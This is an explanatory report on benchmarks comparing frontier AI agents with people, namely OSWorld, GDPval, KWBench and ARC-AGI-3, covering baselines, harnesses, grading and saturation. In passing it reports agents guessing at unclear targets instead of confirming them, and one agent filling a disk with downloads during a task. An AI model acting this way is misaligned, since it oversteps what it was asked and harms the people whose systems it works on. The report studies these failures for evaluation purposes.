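# Do frontier AI models exceed people at contextual judgement and agentic tasks? The tests and what they show

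## What it means for an AI agent to exceed people at a task

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Companies use agents to write software, fill in spreadsheets, search the web and operate desktop programs. Researchers test agents on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and often compare their results with people's. In 2026 several leading figures in AI claimed that the best models outperform people in general, not only on individual benchmarks.

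No single score can show that AI models exceed people in general, because the models' abilities vary too much from task to task. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives an example. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, within the contest's 4.5-hour limit. On ClockBench, a set of 720 questions about pictures of analogue clocks, the best model in March 2026 (GPT-5.4 High) answered 50.6% correctly, while people read 90.1% of the clocks correctly. When people got the time wrong, their median error was three minutes, compared with between one and three hours for the models.

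The two results come from different models, so the contrast describes the field rather than uneven ability in one system. The contrast is also shrinking. By mid-September 2026, the top model read 66.7% of the clocks correctly, compared with 90.7% for people (Illingworth, 2026, *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*). Still, the olympiad result alone would not have revealed the weakness at reading clocks, and an average of the two results would not describe performance on either task.

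### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and images and produces text. The rest of an agent is its harness (also called a scaffold), the software that gives the model tools, memory, instructions and limits. *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works for an agent that operates a computer. The harness sends the model an instruction and a screenshot, and the model replies with a line of code that clicks a point on the screen or types a word. The harness runs the code and sends back a new screenshot. This repeats until the model declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps (15 in the original experiments). A script then checks the state of the machine, for example whether Amazon's cookies are gone from the browser.

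The inspection is necessary because an agent's closing message is weak evidence that it completed the task. Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

An agent's budget can cover time and money as well as steps. *VIALS-AA* (2026), Artificial Analysis' test of reading scientific images, gave every model the same harness and three attempts at each of 161 tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although the Claude model made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task. Across all the models, the cost of a task varied nearly a hundredfold, so a company paying for the work might well rank them differently.

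So a score describes a model and a harness together, at a given budget. Engineers at Anthropic produced full applications in coding sessions lasting several hours by dividing the work among a planner, a generator and an evaluator. They report that harness design substantially affects long coding jobs.

Agents' results also vary from one attempt to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The failures matter to a customer who gets one, though they may not matter to someone who can run the agent several times and keep a result that works.

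### Judgement, knowledge and execution

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to update a client's quote. The folder holds the old quote, a price list and some emails. The price list is last year's, and one of the emails mentions in passing that prices went up in January.

The agent needs knowledge of what a quote contains and how discounts and tax work. It needs execution to open the right files, get the sums right and produce a tidy document. It also needs contextual judgement to decide what to do when the instructions don't settle it, including which facts matter, whether a premise holds, what to ask and what to leave out. Here the premise is that the price list is current. A careful assistant would notice the date, look for the new list, and ask for it if it wasn't there. An agent that stops to ask does better than one that calculates the quote correctly from last year's prices.

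A small change to the set-up removes most of this. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work, includes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a prospective client. Brand and Burnham (2026) explain in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the pricing spreadsheet comes with the request, and the agent has to find certain World Health Organization standards on the web. Apart from the web search, the task is self-contained, meaning that its instructions and files supply everything needed and little else. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) acknowledge as a limitation in *GDPval* that they put the full context in the prompt, whereas in real life it often takes effort to work out the context and what to work on.

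The clearest evidence that judgement is separate from knowledge and skill comes from *KWBench* (Maloo, 2026), which gave 16 models 223 professional scenarios with no hint of what kind of problem each contained. A response that failed any core criterion scored zero. In one scenario, a company receives a takeover offer with a 48-hour deadline and a 60-day exclusivity clause. An experienced adviser takes those terms as a sign that the buyer privately values the company at more than the offer, but models tended to run a standard valuation. Arithmetic was not the obstacle, since every model had a code interpreter.

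The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met the core criteria on 27.9% of the tasks. When models met them, the quality of their work was similar, at around 83%. The responses that scored zero still met roughly half of the remaining criteria, and were thorough, well-organised answers to the wrong problem. When asked directly, the same models could explain the concept they had failed to apply. These scores date from April 2026, and newer models may do better. Maloo also chose scenarios that superficially suggest the wrong analysis, so the scores don't show how often a model would go wrong in ordinary work. But a lack of knowledge or poor execution doesn't easily explain the pattern.

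Simple requests also call for judgement. Someone who asks an agent to "delete old documents to free up space" does not mean the files for a current project or the only copy of anything. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) uses 205 scenarios of this kind, built around the actions available in Apple's Shortcuts app. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of them. Some of the difficulty comes from how the scenarios were selected, since the set includes only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed.

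A lack of restraint can also be a failure of judgement. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on 69 tasks in running software systems. When the target of an instruction was unclear, the agents guessed instead of confirming it, and they were barely more cautious when the possible damage was greater. The paper treats restraint as a property of the whole deployed system, which seems right. A company could set up its harness so that a person must approve every quote before it reaches a client. An outdated price would then do less harm, even if the model failed to notice it.

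### Three ways to compare a model with people

The most direct way to compare a model with people is to give both the same tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on those tasks under specified conditions. It can support a claim that the model gets more of those tasks right than that group did.

Whether a model exceeds people at a task depends heavily on which people it is compared with. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, expert validators scored 81.2%, and models reached 93% in 2025. On MMMU, which mixes college-level questions with diagrams and charts, the best human expert scored 88.6%. ClockBench's human baseline started with five people. Stanford HAI puts many benchmarks on one chart by expressing the top model's score as a percentage of the human baseline, so 105% means 5% better than the human figure. This helps track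 trends, but the same 105% could mean beating a typical specialist on one test and the best one available on another. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI, calls for developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and under what conditions they worked. Readers need these details to check a baseline, though baselines can also go wrong in other ways.

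Much professional work has no answer key, so the usual method is to have a grader choose between the model's work and a professional's. In GDPval, experts from the relevant occupation saw the request and the reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work better than or as good as the professional's. Brand and Burnham favour counting ties because on some tasks the human work leaves little room for improvement. In February 2026, counting ties narrowed the gap between GPT-5.2 Pro (60% wins, 14% ties) and GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting (50% wins, 21% ties) from ten points to three.

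This method can pick up structure, style and relevance, which an exact-match test would miss, but expert graders in GDPval agreed with each other only 71% of the time. The blinding was also imperfect, since Grok, xAI's model, sometimes named itself in its work. Brand and Burnham add that little is known about how much graders think like a paying customer and how much they react to appearances. A win-or-tie rate also counts every loss the same, whether the losing work had a clumsy layout or gave a client the wrong price.

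The remaining comparison uses time. Testers measure how long each task takes a skilled person, then see how long a task a model can complete. Task length always refers to the person's time, though the model may finish in minutes. This puts very different tasks on one scale and lets testers track how the length of tasks that models can complete grows from one model to the next.

Length is only a rough guide to difficulty, though. GDPval tasks took professionals seven hours on average, while projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance work, took 29 by the freelancers' own reports. One of those projects, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. Brand and Burnham attribute such long times to fiddly details that people need time to complete. They also suspect that the tasks differ less in economic value than in length, because two hours of an experienced corporate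 lawyer's time could cost more than the $600 that clients paid for the average freelance project. Judgement in particular may add little to the measured length of a job, since noticing the date on a price list, for example, takes only seconds.

### Grading, elicitation and saturation

Where there is no single right answer, graders often work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. In *Implicit Intelligence*, one criterion for a deletion task is "Agent verified backup status before deletion", which the agent meets only if it calls the backup check before it deletes anything. Work can meet most of a rubric's criteria and still be unusable. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that leading models met 65% of the criteria on staff tasks at Epoch AI, a research organisation, but that their work on every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected if an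 employee had submitted it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that newer models still missed the standard a few weeks later. A good solution can also fail fixed criteria. Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that left the customer better off.

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many tests use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' work. Anthropic advises checking such judges closely against human experts. GDPval's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which experts agreed with each other, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

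Elicitation is testers' effort to get a model's best performance through its harness, tools, time and budget. It can be as simple as better instructions. GDPval reports that GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when its prompt told it to check its documents carefully, and the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether models can reproduce published research, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after a researcher repaired the test and used a less restrictive harness. Part of that gain came from fixing the grading, which had marked 96.12 wrong because it expected 96.124991. The 42% was a poor measure of what the model could do, and a low score on any benchmark may likewise be due to weak elicitation or faulty grading.

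A test is saturated when top scores are so high that it no longer separates models or shows the limits of what they can do. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an agent can learn how an unfamiliar environment works. Even a much better model could hardly score higher. Progress can become hard to see even before a test is saturated, because only the most difficult tasks remain unsolved. Anthropic recounts that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer and more complex work.

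## OSWorld and GDPval: self-contained tasks on which models reached the human score

The best models have overtaken the testers' published human results on both OSWorld, which tests operating a desktop computer, and GDPval, which tests office work. OSWorld's human result is the success rate of students using programs they didn't know, while GDPval's human standard is one piece of work per task by an experienced professional.

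### The OSWorld tasks and the students who tried them

Xie and colleagues built 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. The tasks use free programs such as the LibreOffice suite and the image editor GIMP, and about a quarter involve more than one program. The researchers took ideas from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and often started the machine partway through a piece of work, with files already open. Thirty of the tasks can't be done, and an agent passes those only by declaring them impossible.

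Most OSWorld tasks are short. A later review by Epoch AI put the median at six actions, counting clicks, keystrokes and text entries. It gave the example of filling a picture's background layer with green while leaving the object alone. One of the rare long tasks, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the scores in a spreadsheet, takes 104 actions. The script checks only the final state of the machine, so a model can use any method that produces the correct result.

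OSWorld's human score of 72.36% comes from computer science students who had basic computer skills but had not seen the tasks or used the software before. Their median time per task was just under two minutes, but a good number of tasks took them 15 minutes or more. Epoch AI's reviewers attributed this mainly to learning unfamiliar programs. The score therefore reflects capable beginners, and someone who works in spreadsheets every day would probably do better on the spreadsheet tasks.

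Xie and colleagues don't analyse why the students failed more than a quarter of such simple tasks. Epoch AI's reviewers guess that the causes were a mixture of ambiguous instructions, low motivation and broken tasks. The students' success rate was between 70% and 75% in every category of software, whereas GPT-4's ranged from 3% to 27%. Because the students' rate varied so little, careless work or faulty tasks seem a likelier explanation than unfamiliar software, in which case the human score partly reflects the quality of the test.

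### From 12% to 85%

In April 2024 the best agent, GPT-4 using a text description of the buttons and fields on the screen, completed 12.24% of the tasks. Models that worked from screenshots alone completed less than 6%, and often could not click in the right place. By July 2025 an agent system called CoACT-1 had reached 60.76%, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the research group behind the benchmark. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index put the top score at 66.3%, a little below the students' score.

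Models then passed the human score. R&D World (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified in June 2026. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the OSWorld team's records, listed the same model at 86.0% in August and the best agent system at 90.2%.

The models' lead over the students is large, but the two groups took slightly different versions of the test. The students took the original OSWorld, and the models took OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version released in July 2025. About ten people spent two months working through more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had started to block automated visitors or had changed their layout, so correct answers no longer passed. Booking tasks had gone out of date. Other tasks had several right answers, but the checking script accepted only one. For example, an instruction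 to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document does not specify how to treat the empty line between them. The team made some checks more tolerant, replaced some websites and rewrote vague instructions.

XLANG Lab still kept the human figure of about 72% from the original study. If the students lost marks on faulty tasks that the team has since repaired, they would score higher on the repaired version, but it is hard to tell how much higher without testing people again. A 13-point lead over the human score could shrink considerably, though only a large number of faulty tasks would eliminate it.

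### Objections to the OSWorld scores

After the July repairs, when the top score was almost 70%, Epoch AI's two reviewers still found serious errors in about 10% of the benchmark's tasks. One task asked for rental cars and gave only the dates, but the scoring script also required a pick-up time of noon. Another asked the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet, and the script would have passed an agent that shrank it to an unreadable 10% zoom. About 10% of the tasks relied on live websites, so changes to those sites could make the tasks harder or impossible.

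These faults matter more as scores rise. If a tenth of the tasks are broken, an agent that scores 90% has hardly any room left to improve, and some of its points may come from lax checks. The OSWorld team kept correcting tasks after the review began, so the current error rate may be lower. The corrections also make scores from different months harder to compare, since they may account for part of any gain.

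The reviewers also complained that many tasks in this test of "computer use" require little use of the graphical interface. An agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only terminal commands, and in another 30% it can replace much of the clicking with commands and short programs. For example, an agent can write a few lines of Python to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, whereas a person would work in the spreadsheet itself.

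Someone who only wants the spreadsheet cells filled has no reason to mind if an agent uses code. The shortcut is a stronger objection to the claim that agents now handle a screen as well as people do, because plenty of business software doesn't offer it. Claude Fable 5's 86.0% comes from a leaderboard category in which the harness provides no separate channel for code. That category may still allow some shortcuts, because Epoch AI's reviewers saw models install programming packages even when their harness included no tool for running code.

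Some OSWorld tasks have ambiguous instructions, and resolving the ambiguity takes contextual judgement. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on a slide to the right. That could mean moving the box or moving the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box belongs to a group. One reviewer thought the task hopelessly unclear, while the other guessed the intended answer. The reviewers noticed that people who knew the conventions for slides, images or code better were less likely to find an instruction fatally ambiguous. OSWorld therefore tests a little of the judgement that people gain from working with ordinary documents, but it seldom requires an agent to find out something that nobody has mentioned.

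### OSWorld 2.0 and 2.1

XLANG Lab and its collaborators then built a much harder test, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expenses claim by following a tutorial, matching receipts in an email account to charges in a bank account, and recovering the employee's details from an old report. An email that arrives halfway through changes the claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The team hosts its own copies of the websites, which avoids the trouble with live pages.

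Claude Opus 4.8 had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, but in June 2026 it completed 20.6% of the new tasks, at about $72 per task. It earned 54.8% in partial credit, which reflects how many of a task's checkpoints the agent satisfies. A task has 27 checkpoints on average, so an agent can satisfy 25 of them and still not complete the task. No model in the team's comparison completed any of the tasks that take a person more than 163 minutes.

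The agents failed because they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result, and rarely because they couldn't click or write code. They devoted less than 7% of their activity to recovering from and repairing mistakes. Some finished a job but did damage along the way. One agent noticed that the disk had only about 398 MB free, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled it.

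Scores rose quickly over the following months, though different versions and scoring rules make the gains hard to measure. Vellum, a software company that reproduced Anthropic's results, reports that Claude Fable 5.1 earned 77.9% in partial credit on the August release and completed 41.7% of the tasks. Steel.dev, which tracks agent benchmarks, notes that Anthropic modified tasks and grading for that run. The highest completion rate it lists is 32.0%.

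The highest score is 89.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* labels the test "OSWorld 2.1 (offline set, partial)". "Partial" almost certainly means partial credit, so the share of tasks the model finished may be much lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on the same measure.

| Version and date | Leading result | Scoring | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, April 2024 | 12.24% (GPT-4) | Mostly pass or fail | 72.36%, students new to the software |
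| OSWorld-Verified, August 2026 | 86.0% (Claude Fable 5); 90.2% (best agent system) | Mostly pass or fail | About 72%, carried over from 2024 |
| OSWorld 2.0, June 2026 | 20.6% (Claude Opus 4.8) | Every checkpoint | Median time of about 1.6 hours |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline set, November 2026 | 89.3% (Claude Fable 5.2) | Partial credit | No human score beside the result |

Anthropic gives no human score for OSWorld 2.1. For OSWorld 2.0, the main comparison with people is completion time, not success rate. Two annotators completed each task to check that it was possible, but they were helping to build the test, so their results are a poor guide to how often an outsider would get every checkpoint right.

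The students' 72% can't serve as the human score for OSWorld 2.0, because they did different tasks under different scoring. The two tests are easy to confuse here because OpenAI reports a similar score, 72.6%, for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. Without a human score on the newer tasks, we don't know whether Claude Fable 5.2 exceeds people on them. It may well do so, particularly if the people are beginners and the measure is partial credit.

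### How OpenAI built GDPval

GDPval compares models with much more experienced people than OSWorld does, and on longer tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose 44 mostly digital occupations within them, those with the largest total wages. Professionals from those occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. These professionals had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten who applied. In one task, a supervisor at a private investigation firm must turn two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim.

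Each task went through about five rounds of human review. In one, a reviewer from the same occupation confirmed that a colleague could do the work with the context provided. This is a sensible rule for a fair test, and it makes the tasks self-contained by design. Experts who later graded the work judged 89% of the tasks well specified.

The published comparisons use 220 of the tasks, five from each occupation. Each model tried every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt blind. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest win-or-tie rate, at 47.6%. Claude's strength was presentation, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and getting calculations right.

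Work that lost a comparison was usually still of some use. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to re-rate GPT-5 work that had lost. These experts most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In about 29% of the ratings they judged it bad or worse, including roughly 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, a category for errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23% they preferred the model's work.

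By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached a win-or-tie rate of 74% on GDPval, the highest human-graded score that Brand and Burnham list. They suspected that Claude Opus 4.6 would do better because it led on GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the test, but GDPval-AA cannot show whether models outperform people.

### Why GDPval-AA says nothing about people

GDPval-AA uses the public GDPval tasks but leaves out the professionals' work. A model judge (Gemini 3 Pro in the version Brand and Burnham describe) compares the outputs of two AI models. The results are used to give each model an Elo rating, as in chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. Under the usual formula, the chance that a model rated A beats a model rated B is 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

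Vellum reports 1853 points for Claude Fable 5.1 on GDPval-AA v2, 1824 for Claude Opus 5 and 1711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If those points follow the usual Elo formula, Fable 5.1 should beat Opus 5 in about 54% of comparisons and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 69%. These predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so 1853 could be far above or far below what a typical professional would score. Artificial Analysis would have to include professionals' work in the same comparisons to find out.

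The ratings are still useful for choosing between models. They also suggest that newer models would score higher than GPT-5.2 Pro against the professionals, but they don't show by how much.

### What a win-or-tie rate of 74% means

A win-or-tie rate above 50% does not by itself show that the model matched the professional, because ties count in the model's favour. A model that wins 35% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 45% has a win-or-tie rate of 55%, although it loses more often than it wins.

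If a model and the professionals are equally good, the model's win-or-tie rate should be 50% plus half the tie rate. Graders called a tie in 14% of GPT-5.2 Pro's comparisons. At that tie rate, two equally good professionals would each win half of the remaining 86%, giving each a win-or-tie rate of 43% + 14% = 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and lost 26%. Its win-or-tie rate of 74% is well above 57%, so it did better than the professionals on these tasks.

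But 74% does not mean that the model is better than 74% of professionals, because each task has only one human submission and professionals' work varies. A win rate in the seventies is impressive, but a small team of ordinary professionals could reach it. If three equally skilled people did a task and a manager kept the best result, it would beat a fourth colleague's work three times out of four, leaving ties aside.

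If a second professional, working alone, and the writer of a GDPval task came at random from the same pool, the second professional would score at the parity mark, about 57%. But the task comes from the writer's own work, while a newcomer would have only the prompt and the files. A typical second professional might therefore score below 57%, and the model's lead over the occupation would then be larger than its lead over the task writers. It could also be smaller, because a writer with little incentive may have submitted less than their best work. Brand and Burnham do not know how OpenAI paid the task writers.

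OpenAI could settle this by putting a second professional's work through the same blind grading. Patwardhan and colleagues value the professional time in an average task at $361, so 220 tasks would cost about $80,000 before grading, which seems modest for such a widely quoted result.

Even a model that beats the professional in most comparisons saves only part of the professional's time, because its work has to be reviewed and sometimes redone. GPT-5 finished its work about 90 times faster than the professionals, who took 404 minutes on average, but an expert needed 109 minutes to review each piece. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, a person would still have to do the task 61% of the time. The expected time was therefore about 5 minutes for the model, 109 for the review and 0.61 × 404 = 246 for the remaining human work. The total of 360 minutes is only 1.12 times faster than working without the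 model. A stronger model would save more, but the review would then make up most of the total time.

### Clean inputs and the open web

Self-contained tasks leave out much of what an office worker has to deal with, such as the several applications, many unrelated files, and company policies and strategy that Brand and Burnham mention. An office worker can ask questions and get feedback, whereas a model in GDPval receives one prompt and submits one set of files. The simpler setting gives the model fewer chances to go wrong but also less help than a worker would have.

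Another difficulty is that over half of the tasks involve research on the live web, where pages can disappear. About 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025. A model that does such a task later can look up what happened, which the professional could not. This probably has little effect on the overall score, because so few tasks are involved, but it will favour newer models more as time passes.

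On digital tasks with clear instructions and the necessary files, the best models match or beat the people in these two comparisons. The clear instructions contribute to this performance. In an experiment with GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, removing details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. Newer models may cope better with short prompts, but GPT-5.2 Pro scored its 74% with the full ones.

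## ARC-AGI-3: learning how an unfamiliar environment works

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small computer games built by the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes tests of general intelligence. Unlike GDPval, which gives detailed prompts, it provides almost no instructions, so players have to discover each game's rules and goal by acting. Frontier models could hardly play the games in spring 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra was finishing nearly all the levels in fewer moves than the median human player.

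### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. People see the grid as a picture, whereas models receive it as text. In the prompt, the model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. It is not told what the objects are, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

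Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls. Later levels combine what the player has learned. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains that the designers avoided letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas about objects, shapes, gravity and creatures that pursue goals. One game, for example, is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

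### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions the player takes, which penalises blind trial and error. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a* actions, the level score is (*h*/*a*)². A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and a model that doesn't finish the level gets 0%. A level score can rise a little above 100%, so taking fewer actions than the baseline on one level can make up for taking more on another.

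Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The score for a game is the weighted average of its level scores, capped at the completed levels' share of the total weight. The benchmark score is the average of the game scores.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions. A model finishes level 1 in 10 actions, level 2 in 20 and level 3 in 10, then gets stuck. Its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 4.5/15 = 30%.

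momom2, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, objects that this rule makes any performance below the human baseline look very poor. It is certainly harsh, since a model that finishes every level with three times the baseline number of actions scores only 11%. But the rule doesn't explain away the scores below 1% in spring 2026. A model that only ever finished the first of five levels, at the human pace, would have scored almost 7%.

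ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. The technical report calls the effect negligible, because a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4%. However, a model stopped on level 2 also loses the chance to score on the later levels, which carry most of the weight. Human players instead had a limit of 30 minutes per game.

### What "humans score 100%" means

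ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 each, plus $5 for every game they finished. About ten people usually tried each game, and each person had one attempt. ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two people completed every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that every game passed this test, not that a typical person scores 100%.

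ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts by people at the 25 public games, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48%. momom2's rougher estimate is between 40% and 80%.

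The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed the rule because one lucky choice could set a level's baseline. People who got stuck earlier don't affect the median, so on the hardest levels the baseline can come from only two or three players. A model that scores 100% has therefore done much better than the average tester.

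### From under 1% to 99.9%

When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any frontier model, at 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) describes as a new record.

GPT-6 Astra followed in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. Astra scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations.

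ARC Prize found that, in an adapter run that scored 98.6%, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also found that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games.

Part of Astra's advantage may come from being under less time pressure. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only moves count towards the score, so a model can think for any length of time before each one. The human players had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they finished, which encouraged them to click quickly and see what happened. They would probably have used fewer moves if ARC Prize had paid them to. Astra also cost much more per game, at about $340 ($18,817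 for 55 games in its 99.9% run), compared with about $13 for a person before any bonus.

Several newer models have matched the result. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%, all in November 2026. The harness isn't listed, but the figure for GPT-6 Astra matches its adapter score, so the newer scores probably come from adapters too. The test is now saturated for these models, but not for all models. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored only 5.8%, although it scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles that come with worked examples.

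### Why earlier reasoning matters so much

A model retains nothing from earlier requests except what the harness sends back to it. Suppose it presses a key, sees a block turn, and concludes in its private reasoning that it must line the block up with a gap. The official harness that OpenAI examined in July discarded that reasoning once the model replied with its next move. On the next turn, the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the theory or plan behind them. It had to work out the game again, and if it repeated an experiment to do so, it lost points for the extra action.

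The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most 42 past grids. Games can last much longer. ARC Prize quotes a note that Astra wrote at frame 708 of one game. By then, a model would have lost its record of the early levels, where it learned the controls, just as it reached the levels that count most.

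OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol, so that the model kept its reasoning and received a summary of older messages. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. ARC Prize's adapter made the same two changes for Astra, whose scores and costs (rounded here to the nearest $1,000) varied with the amount of reasoning it did before replying:

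| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,000) | 98.4% ($18,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,000) | 98.4% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this odd result. Without private reasoning, the model may reason in its visible reply, which the harness carries forward. The 96.7% in the adapter column is also surprising, because with reasoning switched off there should be little private reasoning to keep. Better handling of the game's history probably accounts for much of the gain.

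### Which score is the fair one

ARC Prize argues that a common interface makes it possible to compare companies' models like for like, and that a truly general intelligence should be able to decide for itself what to write down. It also has reason to distrust elaborate harnesses. In early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Such a harness may contain much of its designers' understanding of the games.

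OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both work this way. Deleting the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions its users rarely meet. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument before Astra's release. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they are available to every developer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledged that different settings could make companies' scores harder to compare, but found this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

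The adapter score seems fairer for comparison with people, because the human testers had no notepad but could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Scores used to measure progress between models should come from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because only Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

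Even 62.7% may be better than the average human tester's score. But OpenAI's estimate of 48% for people comes from the public games, while Astra's score comes from a private set. ARC Prize's technical report describes the public games as easier than the private set, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

The results from either harness do not show how unfamiliar the games were to the models. ARC Prize believes that companies had trained their models, intentionally or not, on large amounts of data resembling its earlier puzzles. Gemini 3, for instance, used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning although the code was not in the prompt. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the private games different from the public ones and requires companies not to retain the private ones. A company could still train a model on thousands of similar games of its own, which would make a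 high score weaker evidence that the model can learn any new environment. However, many of the human players had presumably also played video games before.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize says it is "not claiming" Astra is artificial general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The games test one part of contextual judgement, because the player has to work out what to aim for. But the player learns that a guess was correct when the game moves on to the next level. An agent that prepares a client's quote from last year's price list gets no such feedback, and may finish without learning that the prices were wrong.

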